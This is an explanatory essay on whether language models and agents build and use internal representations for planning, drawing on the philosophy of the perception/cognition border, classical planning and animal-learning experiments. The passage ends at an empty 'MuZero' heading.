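# Planning, long-horizon reasoning and constructed internal representations in AI systems

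## How language models and agents work, and what is being asked of them

Planning means choosing actions by working out their consequences before taking them. For example, someone sitting in their kitchen and planning a house move in their head can see the table, the boxes and the width of the kitchen door, but most of what matters is out of view. The stairwell of the new building is across town, and the flat as it will be on Saturday, with the bed in pieces and the kettle in a box, does not exist yet. Nothing in the kitchen shows that packing the screwdriver on Thursday will leave them without it on Saturday, when the bed has to come apart, so they have to work that out.

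A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Seeing the kitchen door involves one, but light from the door keeps that representation up to date. Nothing does the same for the stairwell, or for Saturday. The planner has to construct those representations and correct them unaided, which is roughly where some researchers put the border between perception and cognition. AI systems now do work that seems to call for the same ability, and three questions arise about them:

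- Does the system build representations of things that are absent from its current input?
- Does it use them to choose what to do?
- Can it keep them accurate over a long task?

The answers to these questions can differ. Someone may know that the new stairwell is narrow and still send the wide sofa out of habit. Someone else may plan well on Monday but lose track by Friday of which box holds the screwdriver.

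As of November 2026, the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds that some abilities are still improving exponentially but models are weaker at work that needs judgment. It reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, staff at METR, which ran the tests, found none of the evaluations useful.

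### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are numbered entries in a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, and rarer words are split into pieces. For example, "beautiful" is one token, while the city name "Leiden" becomes "Lei" and "den" (from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

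The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the previous layer's, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. These numbers are called the model's activations, and one run through all the layers is called a forward pass. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 forward passes.

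If a model has constructed a representation of something the text does not state, such as where a chess piece stands after ten moves, researchers can look for it in the model's activations. In the standard design, activations flow only from lower layers to higher ones. When the model processes a later token, each layer can use the activations of earlier tokens at the same layer, but a result that first appears near the top can reach the bottom layers only if the model writes it out as a token.

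### Two kinds of training

The model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes, come from training. The first and largest stage is prediction. A language model gives a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

During training, the program checks how much probability the model gave to the actual next token at each position in real text, then adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next. This procedure rewards only better prediction and doesn't explicitly require the model to represent the world that the text describes. Much of the argument about these systems is about whether predicting well enough requires such a representation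 or whether a very large stock of word patterns is sufficient.

Developers next train the model on examples of good answers to instructions, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an attempt, a procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that recognising a good output is typically easier than writing one. Mathematics and programming suit the method because software can check the result. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in those two fields, and that it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research.

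Reinforcement learning matters for planning because training can score a model at the end of a long series of actions, and so favour an early step that helps only later. The model may not choose that step by looking ahead, since it can learn which action tends to go well in which situation without predicting what the action will lead to.

### Chain of thought

Around 2022, language models were bad at school arithmetic. GSM8K is a test of 8,500 word problems about as hard as sharing four trays of two dozen cookies among 16 people. According to van Duijn and colleagues, models got 16% right when they had to answer immediately, and 47% when Wei and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt so that the model wrote out intermediate steps first. Kojima and colleagues later found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" helped on many problems without any examples.

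This intermediate writing is called the chain of thought. It helps because a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and so a fixed amount of computation. Writing "4 × 24 = 96" gives the model another pass for each token and adds the 96 to the input, where every later pass can use it.

Current models no longer need the hint because they are trained to reason in writing before they answer. They may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning for one problem, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, and the user typically sees at most a summary.

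### What an agent carries from one step to the next

A language model on its own is a function from text to text. Its weights do not change while people use it, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Everything it should take into account must fit in the context window, the maximum number of input and output tokens it can handle in one call. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists windows of up to a million tokens for the company's Claude models and compares the window to working memory. It also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills.

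An agent is a model that can act and observe the results. The ordinary software around the model, called a harness, makes this possible. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as determining, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when it stops. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reduces the harness's job to giving the model everything useful at every step and nothing irrelevant or misleading.

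In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows a single request through Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, the rules about which folders the agent may change, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. The prompt does not include the contents of the README, so the model writes some reasoning and a request to run a command that displays the file. The harness runs the command, builds a second prompt by adding the reasoning, the command and the file's contents to the end of the first, and calls the model again.

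The model's only input on the second call is that longer prompt, which includes a record of its request for the file. It has no other memory of making the request. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a message to the user instead of another command.

| Information | At the next step | After the harness shortens the history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Unchanged | Unchanged |
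| Instructions, commands and their results | In the prompt, word for word | Partly replaced by a summary |
| Written reasoning | Usually in the prompt during a run of commands | Depends on the product |
| Activations | Recomputed from the prompt, or reused from a cache | Gone where the text behind them is gone |
| Files the agent has changed | Still there, but the model has to read them again | Still there, but the model has to read them again |

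So in the short run an agent loses very little. As long as the text stays in the prompt, the model can recompute the activations that went with it. The trouble starts when the text has to go. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the constraint as a budget,

C ≥ S + M + T + H + R

where C is the size of the window and the other terms are the system's standing instructions, retrieved memory, tool definitions, the history so far and the space kept free for the output. The history keeps growing while C stays put. When the total nears the limit, harnesses resort to compaction, which replaces the history with something shorter. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the replacement now includes an encrypted item meant to preserve more of the model's grasp of the conversation than a plain summary would.

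Compaction requires choosing what to keep before anyone knows what the task will need. A detail that looks trivial at step 40 may be left out of the summary and then be needed at step 300. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* acknowledges that irreversible choices of this kind can lead to failures. Anthropic therefore keeps a complete log outside the context window, from which the agent can fetch earlier events.

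Written reasoning is kept less consistently than commands and results. In documentation from the GPT-5.5 period, OpenAI describes reasoning as dropping out between turns of a conversation, but recommends that developers pass it back during a run of tool calls. Newer Claude models can reuse reasoning from earlier turns, with some exceptions. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that when a developer switches a conversation to a model that cannot read the earlier reasoning, the interface drops it and the new model answers without it. An agent can therefore have a record of a decision without the reasons for it.

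An agent whose work runs over several sessions has to leave notes, because each new session "begins with no memory of what came before," as Anthropic's engineers put it in a quotation in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*. Tools like the one described in Anthropic's *Memory tool* let the model write files in one session and read them in another. This complicates the three questions, because an agent's files may contain a representation that the model itself does not currently hold. Claims about what "the AI" keeps track of need to specify whether they concern the model alone or the model together with its harness and notes.

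### Why a good score does not settle the matter

When a language model names the winning move in a chess puzzle, the move alone doesn't show how the model found it. The model may have seen the position and its solution in its training text. It may have tried one continuation after another, in its written reasoning or with a chess program, and kept the one that worked. Or its activations may represent the position and how each move would change it.

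There is evidence that language models rely partly on memorisation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes from three experiments that benchmark scores reflect some memorised questions and answers, some generalisation between examples the model has seen, and some reliance on surface wording. McCoy and colleagues found a subtler sign, in work reviewed by van Duijn and colleagues. When GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple code, it succeeded 51% of the time if the hidden message was a likely English sentence and 13% of the time if it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. Later reasoning models do much better at this, but the likelihood of the answer still affects them.

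Search can produce success that is due largely to the harness. In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, for instance, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) works. A method called tree of thoughts solved 74% of a set of these puzzles. The model proposes next steps and judges how promising each one looks, while the harness, a small conventional program, keeps track of the branches and backs out of dead ends. The combined system plans in the ordinary sense of the word, but its score doesn't show how much of the planning the model does.

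Convincing output is not reliable evidence that a system has a model of the situation. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) surveys benchmarks of systems that generate simulated scenes. Their results show that a scene can look realistic yet be badly wrong about what an action would do.

None of this shows that the systems only repeat what they have read. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks in made-up languages to argue that models do abstract over meaning. It also argues that comparing outputs with an answer key is not enough to show how a model reached its answers. A failed test also doesn't show that a model lacks the ability being tested. The model may have failed because of the required answer format, just as a child may fail because the question confused her.

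One way to narrow the options down is to change the task so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. In a classic puzzle from developmental psychology, Maxi's chocolate is moved from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out, and the question is where he will look for it. The textbook answer is the blue cupboard, but if the doors are transparent, he can see that the chocolate is in the green one. Unfamiliar environments such as the games of ARC-AGI-3 serve a similar purpose. Researchers can also check whether the model's activations show where Maxi believes the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. If they do, that is some evidence that the model represents his belief, and if altering those activations changes the model's answer, that is some evidence that it uses the representation.

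Such work requires access to the weights, which mostly restricts it to small models and narrow tasks, unless the developers of large models do it themselves. Van Duijn and colleagues found growing evidence from model internals about world models in language models working alone, mainly in settings such as board games. They list no such evidence for agents acting in an environment, only a few studies of behaviour. Researchers therefore still have to rely mostly on what agents do to answer the third question, whether a system can keep its representations accurate over a long task.

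## What separates cognition from perception

Someone sitting in the kitchen and planning a house move sees the table and thinks about the stairwell across town. The difference between seeing and thinking seems obvious, but philosophers and psychologists have found it hard to state. It matters here because it underlies an argument that a system that plans must have something beyond perception, since perception tracks what is present and planning concerns what is absent. Whether that argument works depends on what perception is.

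Seeing the colour and position of a nearby object is a clear case of perception. Nes, Sundberg and Watzl (2021), in *The perception/cognition distinction*, list thinking, reasoning, problem-solving and planning as clear cases of cognition. They observe that thought can be about the remote past, the distant future and the purely abstract, but perception cannot.

A general rule for distinguishing cognition from perception is harder to give. *Border Disputes* (Clarke and Beck, 2023) reviews five kinds of proposal, including some based on how a state feels or whether a person can revise it. The three kinds most directly relevant to planning concern what keeps a state going, what form its representations take, and what information the process behind it can use.

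### Stimulus-dependence

A person in Times Square who closes their eyes stops seeing it but can still think about, remember or picture it. In 2018 the philosopher Jacob Beck based a definition on this difference, proposing that perceptual states are stimulus-dependent and cognitive states are not. A state is stimulus-dependent if the energy now reaching the sense organs, such as light on the retina, causes and sustains it. Philosophers call this energy the proximal stimulus, to distinguish it from the object the light comes from.

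Beck defined perception by its function because hallucinations seem to show that perceptual states don't always depend on a stimulus. Someone may have an experience just like seeing a face when no light from a face reaches the eye. *Perception needs modular stimulus-control* (Nes, 2023) examines a version of Beck's definition in which a type of state is perceptual if all its occurrences necessarily have the function of being stimulus-dependent, and cognitive otherwise. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood, and a hallucination can likewise come from a misfiring mechanism whose function is to produce stimulus-dependent states. Clarke and Beck compare it to a basketball shot, which is still a shot when it misses.

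Applying this definition requires knowing what a mechanism is for. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome lose their sight through eye disease and then have vivid visual hallucinations. Beck counts these as perceptual because a brain-imaging study found activity in areas closely linked to vision. Later work suggests that the brain's expectations produce the hallucinations when the eyes supply too little information to correct them, a process that seems more like imagination.

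Thoughts about what one is looking at raise the opposite problem. When someone looks at a cup and thinks, "That cup is chipped," the word "that" picks out the cup only because light from it reaches the thinker's eyes. The thought therefore seems to need the stimulus as much as seeing the cup does. To exclude such thoughts, Beck's final definition requires every representational element of a perceptual state to have the function of being stimulus-dependent, which the concepts in the thought do not have. In his example, an observer who remembers what a species of bird looks like can correctly think "that bird is spotty" when the bird is too far away for any spots to be visible.

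Nes doubts that this is enough. Someone might think, in effect, that *this* is *thus* just by attending to the cup and its colour, without using any further concept. That thought would count as perception under Beck's definition.

Ben Phillips, another philosopher, applies a similar criterion to processes. He holds that a process is perceptual if and only if its function is to represent things in the environment under the causal control of the proximal stimuli that come from them. Causal control means that each stimulus in a sequence causes the corresponding representation, as each stud on the roll of a music box causes a note. Nes prefers this wording because it clearly allows for delay. A signal from a toe can take a tenth of a second to reach the brain, so the sensation can depend on pressure from a moment earlier.

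Nes also gives a counterexample to both versions. A radio commentator's job is to report a match as its events reach her eyes. If sand got in her eyes and she guessed the next few passes correctly, her listeners could still complain that they had not really been following the game. Her reports therefore have the function of depending on visual stimuli, but producing them is a skilled use of language and knowledge rather than perception. Nes concludes that having this function is necessary but not sufficient for perception.

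### Whether the criterion makes perception too narrow

When a horse stands with its front half behind a wall, a viewer sees a whole horse that continues behind the wall. Psychologists call this amodal completion. No light comes from the hidden half, and someone who had never seen a horse could not fill it in correctly, so some critics argue that this kind of completion is cognitive by Beck's criterion. Everyday scenes mostly contain animals, tools and faces, so much of what people ordinarily call seeing would be cognitive too. Visual recognition raises a similar problem. People can pick out a type of picture, such as a bear catching fish, when it appears for only 13 milliseconds, but recognising it seems to involve concepts that they can also use with their eyes closed. If these critics are right, perception includes only the early processing of colour, edges and motion.

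Clarke and Beck reply that the visible half of the animal sustains the representation of the whole animal. If the viewer closes their eyes, both halves disappear. Background knowledge can influence a perceptual state without making it cognitive, and recognition may be partly perceptual and partly cognitive. This seems a fair answer about the hidden half, but it implies that a perceptual state can represent something that sends no light to the eye, which matters for the argument about planning.

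Tyler Burge objects to Beck's criterion on different grounds, because it classifies two brief visual memory stores as cognition. One retains detailed information for up to half a second after a stimulus has gone, and the other keeps the scene stable during eye movements that last 30 to 50 milliseconds. Clarke and Beck consider a longer time window, or a further requirement for cognition that would leave such memories in neither category. The further requirement looks better, because without it a visual trace from the last half-second would count as a thought.

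### Block's account of format

A map and a list of directions can describe the same route in different formats. Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, argues that perception and cognition differ in this way. He holds that perception has three properties by its very nature, while cognition has none of them by its nature:

- Perception is iconic, meaning that differences of degree in the representation track and mirror differences of degree in what it represents. The height of the mercury in a thermometer does this for temperature.
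- It is nonpropositional, meaning that it lacks the logical structure that reasoning requires, such as "not" and "or".
- It is nonconceptual, meaning that it does not contain concepts, which for Block are the elements of propositional representations.

Some of the evidence comes from ambiguous figures, such as a line drawing of a cube in which either of two faces can look nearer. The viewer sees one arrangement and then the other, but never sees "this face or that one is nearer". Other evidence comes from experiments on infants, which Beck describes in his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. When a red object goes behind a screen and a green one comes out, infants under eleven months often look no longer than if the colour had stayed the same, though they do look longer when the shape changes. They can evidently see colour, because they fixate on a red disk against a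 green background. Block infers that they see colours without using colour concepts.

According to the review, much of perception is iconic, but probably not all of it. Iconic representations mirror degrees in what they represent, such as degrees of brightness or distance. Being a face, or being inside something, apparently does not come in degrees, so a representation of it has none to mirror.

Mental imagery is a harder problem. Someone deciding whether a sofa will fit through a doorway may picture it turning, and Block agrees that the picture is iconic. He counts the whole process as cognition because reasoning uses the image, which he describes as perceptual material in a "cognitive envelope". In *Between Perception and Thought*, a reply to Block's book, Beck asks what the envelope is. If an image becomes cognitive by entering working memory, then something other than format marks the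 border between perception and cognition. If it becomes cognitive by joining a sentence-like representation, then there should be no cognition without such representations.

Beck thinks it does exist, and his best example is the long-tailed hummingbird, which often flies more than half a kilometre for nectar. A bird that returns to a flower too soon will find it empty, and one that waits too long may lose the nectar to a competitor. The bird needs to combine how fast a flower refills with how long ago it was last empty, and experiments with artificial flowers showed that hummingbirds time their visits accordingly. Beck argues that the bird can do the whole calculation with iconic representations of quantities. These representations are not perceptual, because the nectar is out of sight, and the calculation doesn't require sentences or logic.

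Beck concludes that Block has found a border between propositional thought and everything else. Block allows that "perhaps" this would be the best description. The hummingbird example matters more for planning than what the border is called, because it suggests that a creature can represent absent things in a format much like that of perception.

Block also objects to stimulus-dependence. A judgment that only puts a current perception into concepts, without inference, seems to depend on the stimulus as much as the perception does. Beck replies that such a judgment needs the stimulus to start but not to continue, since a person can look at Times Square, close their eyes and keep the judgment in mind. This reply works only if the judgment is the same state before and after the person closes their eyes. Block could say that a memory has replaced the original judgment, and the example doesn't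 rule that out.

Block also repeats Jake Quilty-Dunn's complaint that Beck's definition makes perception nonconceptual by fiat. Beck answers that he designed the definition to fit the evidence, and he has since revised it with O'Callaghan. In the newer version, perception and cognition are collections of capacities. A capacity is perceptual if it can operate in a stimulus-dependent way and cognitive if it can operate in a stimulus-independent way, and some capacities are both. For example, seeing a sofa go through a doorway and picturing it may use the same capacity in these two ways.

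### Modularity, and how many borders there are

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Jerry Fodor took this kind of case as evidence that perception is modular. His central idea was encapsulation, which means that a perceptual system interprets its input using only its own limited store of information. Cognition, by contrast, can in principle use any belief to answer any question. For instance, someone's beliefs about evolution may depend on their beliefs about astronomy.

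There is evidence against both the claim that perception is encapsulated, meaning unaffected by what a person knows, and the claim that cognition isn't. Some experiments suggest that knowing the usual colour of bananas makes a grey banana look slightly yellow, though others dispute the results. The sense of approximate number seems encapsulated, because it produces illusions that persist when people know better, yet people also use it for mental arithmetic. Block thinks that cognition often influences perception but that there is still a border between them. For Nes, a perceptual process is controlled by stimuli and also lacks access to the person's general outlook. The second criterion explains why the commentator's description of a tackle isn't perception, since she can use anything she knows about football.

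The proposals classify the hard cases as follows.

| Case | Stimulus-dependence | Format | Modularity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | Perceptual if the mechanism's function is to depend on stimuli | Hard to tell from imagery, which may share its format | Perceptual if an encapsulated visual system produced it |
| "That cup is chipped" | Cognitive, because its concepts can work without the stimulus | Cognitive, because it is a proposition | Cognitive, because any belief may bear on it |
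| Half-hidden horse | Perceptual, because the visible half keeps it going | Perceptual if the filled-in part is iconic and uses no concepts | Perceptual if general knowledge does not guide the filling-in |
| Picturing a sofa in a doorway | Cognitive | Iconic, but Block counts it as cognitive | Cognitive if beliefs can shape the image |

Researchers disagree about how to interpret this mixed picture. Some look for one correct criterion, and others, like Nes, combine several. Phillips, a pluralist, holds that the mind contains several equally legitimate borders. Eliminativists deny that any real border exists, often because they think expectation and sensation interact at every level of the brain. Clarke and Beck point out that a border can be real without being perfectly sharp, like the one between Canada and the United States.

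Pluralism seems most useful here, since different questions may need different borders between perception and cognition. A researcher who wants to know whether infants can reason logically may need Block's border. For planning, the border to use is stimulus-dependence, because the relevant difference is whether current input sustains and corrects a state.

### Representing what is not there

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors drew a similar distinction for animals in *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition* (1996). A cued representation stands for something in the animal's current situation, or something that a recent situation triggered. A detached representation stands for something neither present nor recently triggered. Gärdenfors's example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips its leaves, and goes back to fish for termites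 with it. He thinks this behaviour is very hard to explain unless the chimpanzee has a detached representation of a stick and its use.

The chimpanzee saw the hill a few minutes ago, so its representation of the hill could be cued. Its representation of the finished tool is more likely to be detached, because the tool does not exist when the chimpanzee sets off. Alternatively, the animal may have learned a routine in which one step prompts the next, which is one reason researchers have since run controlled experiments on animal planning. Gärdenfors's distinction also differs from Beck's. Beck would not count a memory of food seen ten seconds ago as perceptual, because it no longer depends on the stimulus, but Gärdenfors would still count it as cued.

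In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), the philosopher Elisabeth Camp argues that conceptual thought requires the ability to recombine one's representational abilities into many different thoughts, without directly confronting the situations those thoughts represent. She calls this independence from the immediate situation stimulus-independence. Having a state about something absent is therefore not enough. Someone who can think that the sofa is in the hall and that the bed is in the van can also think that the sofa is in the van, although nobody has put it there. A planner needs this ability because most of the situations they consider will never happen.

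In *Doing without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio focus on what a task requires. They respond to researchers who explained intelligent behaviour by close interaction between body and surroundings, with few or no internal representations. Clark and Toribio accept that this explanation may work for walking or avoiding obstacles, but argue that some problems are "representation-hungry". One kind involves things that are absent, non-existent or counterfactual. Another requires sensitivity to properties with no simple physical signature. For example, someone sorting valuable objects from worthless ones may need to group a ring with a stamp, though no single pattern of light marks them both.

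A house move requires reasoning about things that are out of sight, such as the stairwell, and about categories that no camera could detect from shape and colour alone, such as "things we will need on the first night".

### The argument from absence

The argument at the start of this section needs a premise that people usually leave unstated. In full, it runs:

1. Perceptual states have the function of tracking what is present.
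2. Planning needs states about what is absent.
3. A state about what is absent does not have the function of tracking what is present.
4. Therefore planning needs states that are not perceptual.

The claim about the function of perception follows from Beck's definition but not from Block's, since iconic format alone implies nothing about what is present. But Block also distinguishes imagery from perception on the grounds that imagery does not have the function of being stimulus-dependent, so he could probably accept the claim.

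The unstated premise is false if "absent" only means "out of sight". Light from the visible half of the horse still supports the viewer's representation of the hidden half, so if the horse moves, the viewer's sense of where its head is moves too. The premise becomes plausible if "absent" means that no current stimulus keeps the representation accurate, as with a belief about the stairwell that nothing in the kitchen will correct if it is wrong.

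Anti-representationalists dispute the claim that planning needs states about absent things. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that moved around busy rooms by reacting to their sensors, and argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that such a machine does better to use the world as its own model. A habit can also produce behaviour that suits the future. Someone who always packs the screwdriver last because earlier moves went badly will be better prepared for Saturday's move, but the habit need not represent that move. In *Representation-Hunger Reconsidered* (2014), Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin argue more generally that sensitivity to absent things cannot settle whether cognition involves representations. If simpler kinds of cognition can do without them, this sensitivity may also come from an organism's history of interactions.

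These objections succeed against inferring a representation merely from behaviour that suits the future. They are weaker if planning means working out consequences before acting, because something in the system must then depend, before the action, on what its consequences would be. That dependence can make a choice right or wrong about the future, which is most of what "representation" means in this debate. Degenaar and Myin could still reject the term, but the more practical disagreement is about how much intelligent behaviour involves planning in this sense and how much is well-trained habit.

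So the argument is sound if "absent" is taken in the stronger sense, but its conclusion is modest. The conclusion is about states, and on Beck and O'Callaghan's view the same capacity can produce both perceptual and cognitive states. Planning may therefore not need a separate capacity. It also doesn't follow that the states are sentence-like or conscious.

### What counts as a stimulus for a language model

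Beck's definition relies on functions, and Nes notes that these can come from design as well as from nature, as in a robot's perceptual system. The definition can therefore apply to machines in principle. For a language model, the obvious candidate for the stimulus is the prompt. But the model can't compute anything without input tokens, and all its activations in a forward pass result from those tokens and its fixed weights. If causal dependence on the input were enough for perception, all of the model's processing would be perception.

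Nes describes a similar human case, in which a listener follows a match on the radio by picturing each event as the commentator reports it. The words control the mental image step by step, and the image's function is to be controlled this way. Nes still classes the picturing as cognitive, because the listener can draw on anything they know to turn the words into a scene. Similarly, when a model reads a description of a room, the text causes an activation that represents the door's position, but the door itself is not in the text, and the text may not specify where it is.

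Format does not help much in separating cognition from perception in a text-only model. Written language already has the sentence-like format that Block associates with cognition, so by that standard the model's processing would count as cognition from the first token. Block bases his account mainly on vision in living creatures and is less certain about what it implies for robots.

It is more useful to ask what a state represents. An activation that registers the word "bishop" represents part of the input. An activation that registers the bishop's square, when the text only lists moves, represents something the model had to work out. Both depend causally on the prompt, but only the second is a constructed representation. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because some facts follow trivially from the text. For example, if the text puts a cup on a table, it follows that the table is under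 the cup.

When the model generates a token, the software adds it to the input, and the next forward pass receives it in the same way as a token from the user. For that pass, the token is a stimulus like the rest of the prompt. Over the whole run, though, it is a product of the model's own earlier work, and the run can continue for thousands of tokens with nothing new from outside. Similarly, a person who writes down half of a calculation and reads it back sees figures that they produced themselves.

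Even for people, it is unclear exactly what counts as a stimulus. *On the Boundary Between Perception and Cognition* raises the questions of whether the term would cover neural responses that reach the visual cortex directly, and what sort of dependence Beck's criterion requires. For language models, it is sensible to specify whether a claim is about a single forward pass or the whole run. For a single forward pass, the model's earlier writing is part of the input. For the whole run, that writing is something the system produced, and whether it is part of the system's mind is a further question, much like the old question of whether a person's notebook is part of their mind.

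### Four tests

A constructed representation that can support planning should pass four tests. Suppose a model reads the first fifteen moves of a chess game as text and has to choose the next one.

1. The state is about something absent from the input. The text lists moves and nowhere states which piece is on which square. A state that only registers that the last move involved a bishop does not pass.
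2. The system built the state. If the model's training text included the same opening with a description of the resulting position, the model may simply have retrieved it. A game that nobody has played before is a better case. And if the harness supplies a diagram of the board, the harness has done the work.
3. The system's behaviour depends on the state. Activations may contain information about the board that plays no part in the choice of move. Researchers can check by altering the activations and seeing whether the move changes.
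4. The system can vary the state to answer what-if questions. It should be able to work out where the pieces would be if the bishop had gone elsewhere, without losing track of where they really are.

The half-hidden horse shows why the last test is necessary. No light from the horse's head reaches the viewer, but the viewer's visual system fills it in, so someone who wants to stroke the horse will walk to the correct end of the wall. But to work out what the horse would do if a dog barked, they have to imagine the dog. The hummingbird is a less clear case, because its well-timed visits don't show whether it could work out what would change if a rival had just emptied a flower.

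A model can pass all four tests at one moment and still fail later. It could represent the board correctly at move fifteen, use that representation, explore alternatives to it, and still have the bishop on the wrong square by move forty.

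## What planning is and whether it needs an internal model

To answer a what-if question about a chess game, a player needs a way to get from a position and a possible move to the position that would follow. AI researchers put that step at the centre of their definition of planning. A planning problem consists of:

- a set of states, which are the ways the world can be
- a set of actions
- a transition function T, where T(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s
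- a starting state s₀
- a goal G, which is the set of states that count as success.

A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ that takes the starting state to a goal state:

T(… T(T(s₀, a₁), a₂) …, aₙ) ∈ G

Planning is the search, before acting, for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. When outcomes are certain, a function T(s, a) gives the state s′ that results from taking action a in state s. When they are uncertain, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of ending up in s′ replaces T, and the planner looks for actions that are likely to reach the goal.

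A planner rarely has the true transition function, so it has to use an approximation. Reinforcement learning researchers usually use "world model" to mean this approximation, but others use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the systems now called world models.

### Three blocks on a table

Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A hand can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. Gerald Sussman used this problem in the 1970s to show a flaw in a natural way of planning, which is to split the goal into "A on B" and "B on C" and achieve them one after the other.

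If the hand starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then has to take A off again before it can put B on C. If it starts with "B on C", it can put B on C immediately, but C is still on A, so it has to remove both B and C before it can move A.

The solution takes three moves and switches between the subgoals:

| Move | Towers afterwards, from bottom to top |
| --- | --- |
| Start | A–C, and B alone |
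| C to the table | A, B and C, each alone |
| B onto C | C–B, and A alone |
| A onto B | C–B–A |

A program can find this solution by working outwards from the start. Three arrangements are one move away, five more are two moves away, and the last four, including the goal, are three moves away. Together with the starting arrangement, these are all 13 possible arrangements of three blocks.

With so few arrangements, a machine could manage without any search by storing the best move for each one. This stops being practical very quickly. For n blocks, the number of arrangements is the sum, over every possible number of towers k, of

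C(n − 1, k − 1) × n! / k!

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 things from n − 1. This gives 13 arrangements for three blocks, 501 for five and 58,941,091 for ten. The best move also depends on the goal, so a complete table needs an entry for every pair of arrangement and goal. For ten blocks, that is about 3.5 quadrillion entries.

A third option is for a program to move every misplaced block to the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This rule solves any blocks problem in at most twice the minimum number of moves, and on Sussman's problem it produces the three-move solution. The program doesn't predict anything, because whoever wrote the rule had already worked out that it would succeed. So a correct answer to a blocks problem, like a correct move in a chess puzzle, doesn't show how the solver found it.

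### Models and habits

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thinking uses a "small-scale model" of reality and of one's own possible actions. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but works like the tides in the ways that matter for predicting them. Craik thought an animal with such a model in its head could try out several actions, choose the best, and react to situations before they arose.

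The alternative is a habit, or in machine terms a model-free policy. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe model-free methods as estimating the best policy, or the value of situations, directly from interactions with the environment. A common method, Q-learning, keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state, which estimates how much reward will eventually follow. After each step the agent adjusts the number:

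Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the state it reached, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ makes later rewards count for less. After using s′ to make the adjustment, the agent keeps no record of that state. After training in a maze, it may have learned that turning left is worth 7 and turning right is worth 4, but not where either turn leads. It can still navigate well until the food moves or a path closes. Then it has to relearn these values by experience.

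Edward Tolman's experiments on rats used this difference. In 1930, he and Charles Honzik ran rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. Some rats always found food at the end, and their errors fell steadily. Others found no food until day 11 and improved only a little before then. By day 12, they were making about as few errors as the rats that had always found food. They could hardly have learned 14 correct turns from a single rewarded run. Apparently they had already learned the layout but had no reason to use it until there was food, which psychologists call latent learning.

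In another experiment, Tolman and Honzik gave rats three routes to food: short, medium and long. The short and medium routes shared their final stretch. When the experimenters blocked the short route near its beginning, the rats usually took the medium one. When the block was on the shared stretch, most of them went back and took the long route instead of the medium one. Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results.

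The detour experiment is the harder one to explain without a model. An agent could remember, for each place, which other places it usually reaches from there, and separately how good each place is. Once it found food, it could revalue the whole maze, so it would show latent learning. But it formed its memory of where it usually goes while the old routes were open, so a new block would mislead it. Evan Russek and colleagues demonstrated this with simulations in 2017. An animal that copes with the block must be able to work out the consequences of the change.

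Psychologists have turned this kind of reasoning into general criteria. In *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*, Seed, Clayton and colleagues use two to decide whether behaviour is goal-directed. First, the behaviour must change as soon as the value of the goal changes, even if the animal has not experienced the action leading to that goal since the change. If a rat has become ill from a food, for instance, it should press the lever for that food less often the next time it sees the lever. Second, the behaviour must be sensitive to whether the action causes the result.

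### MuZero

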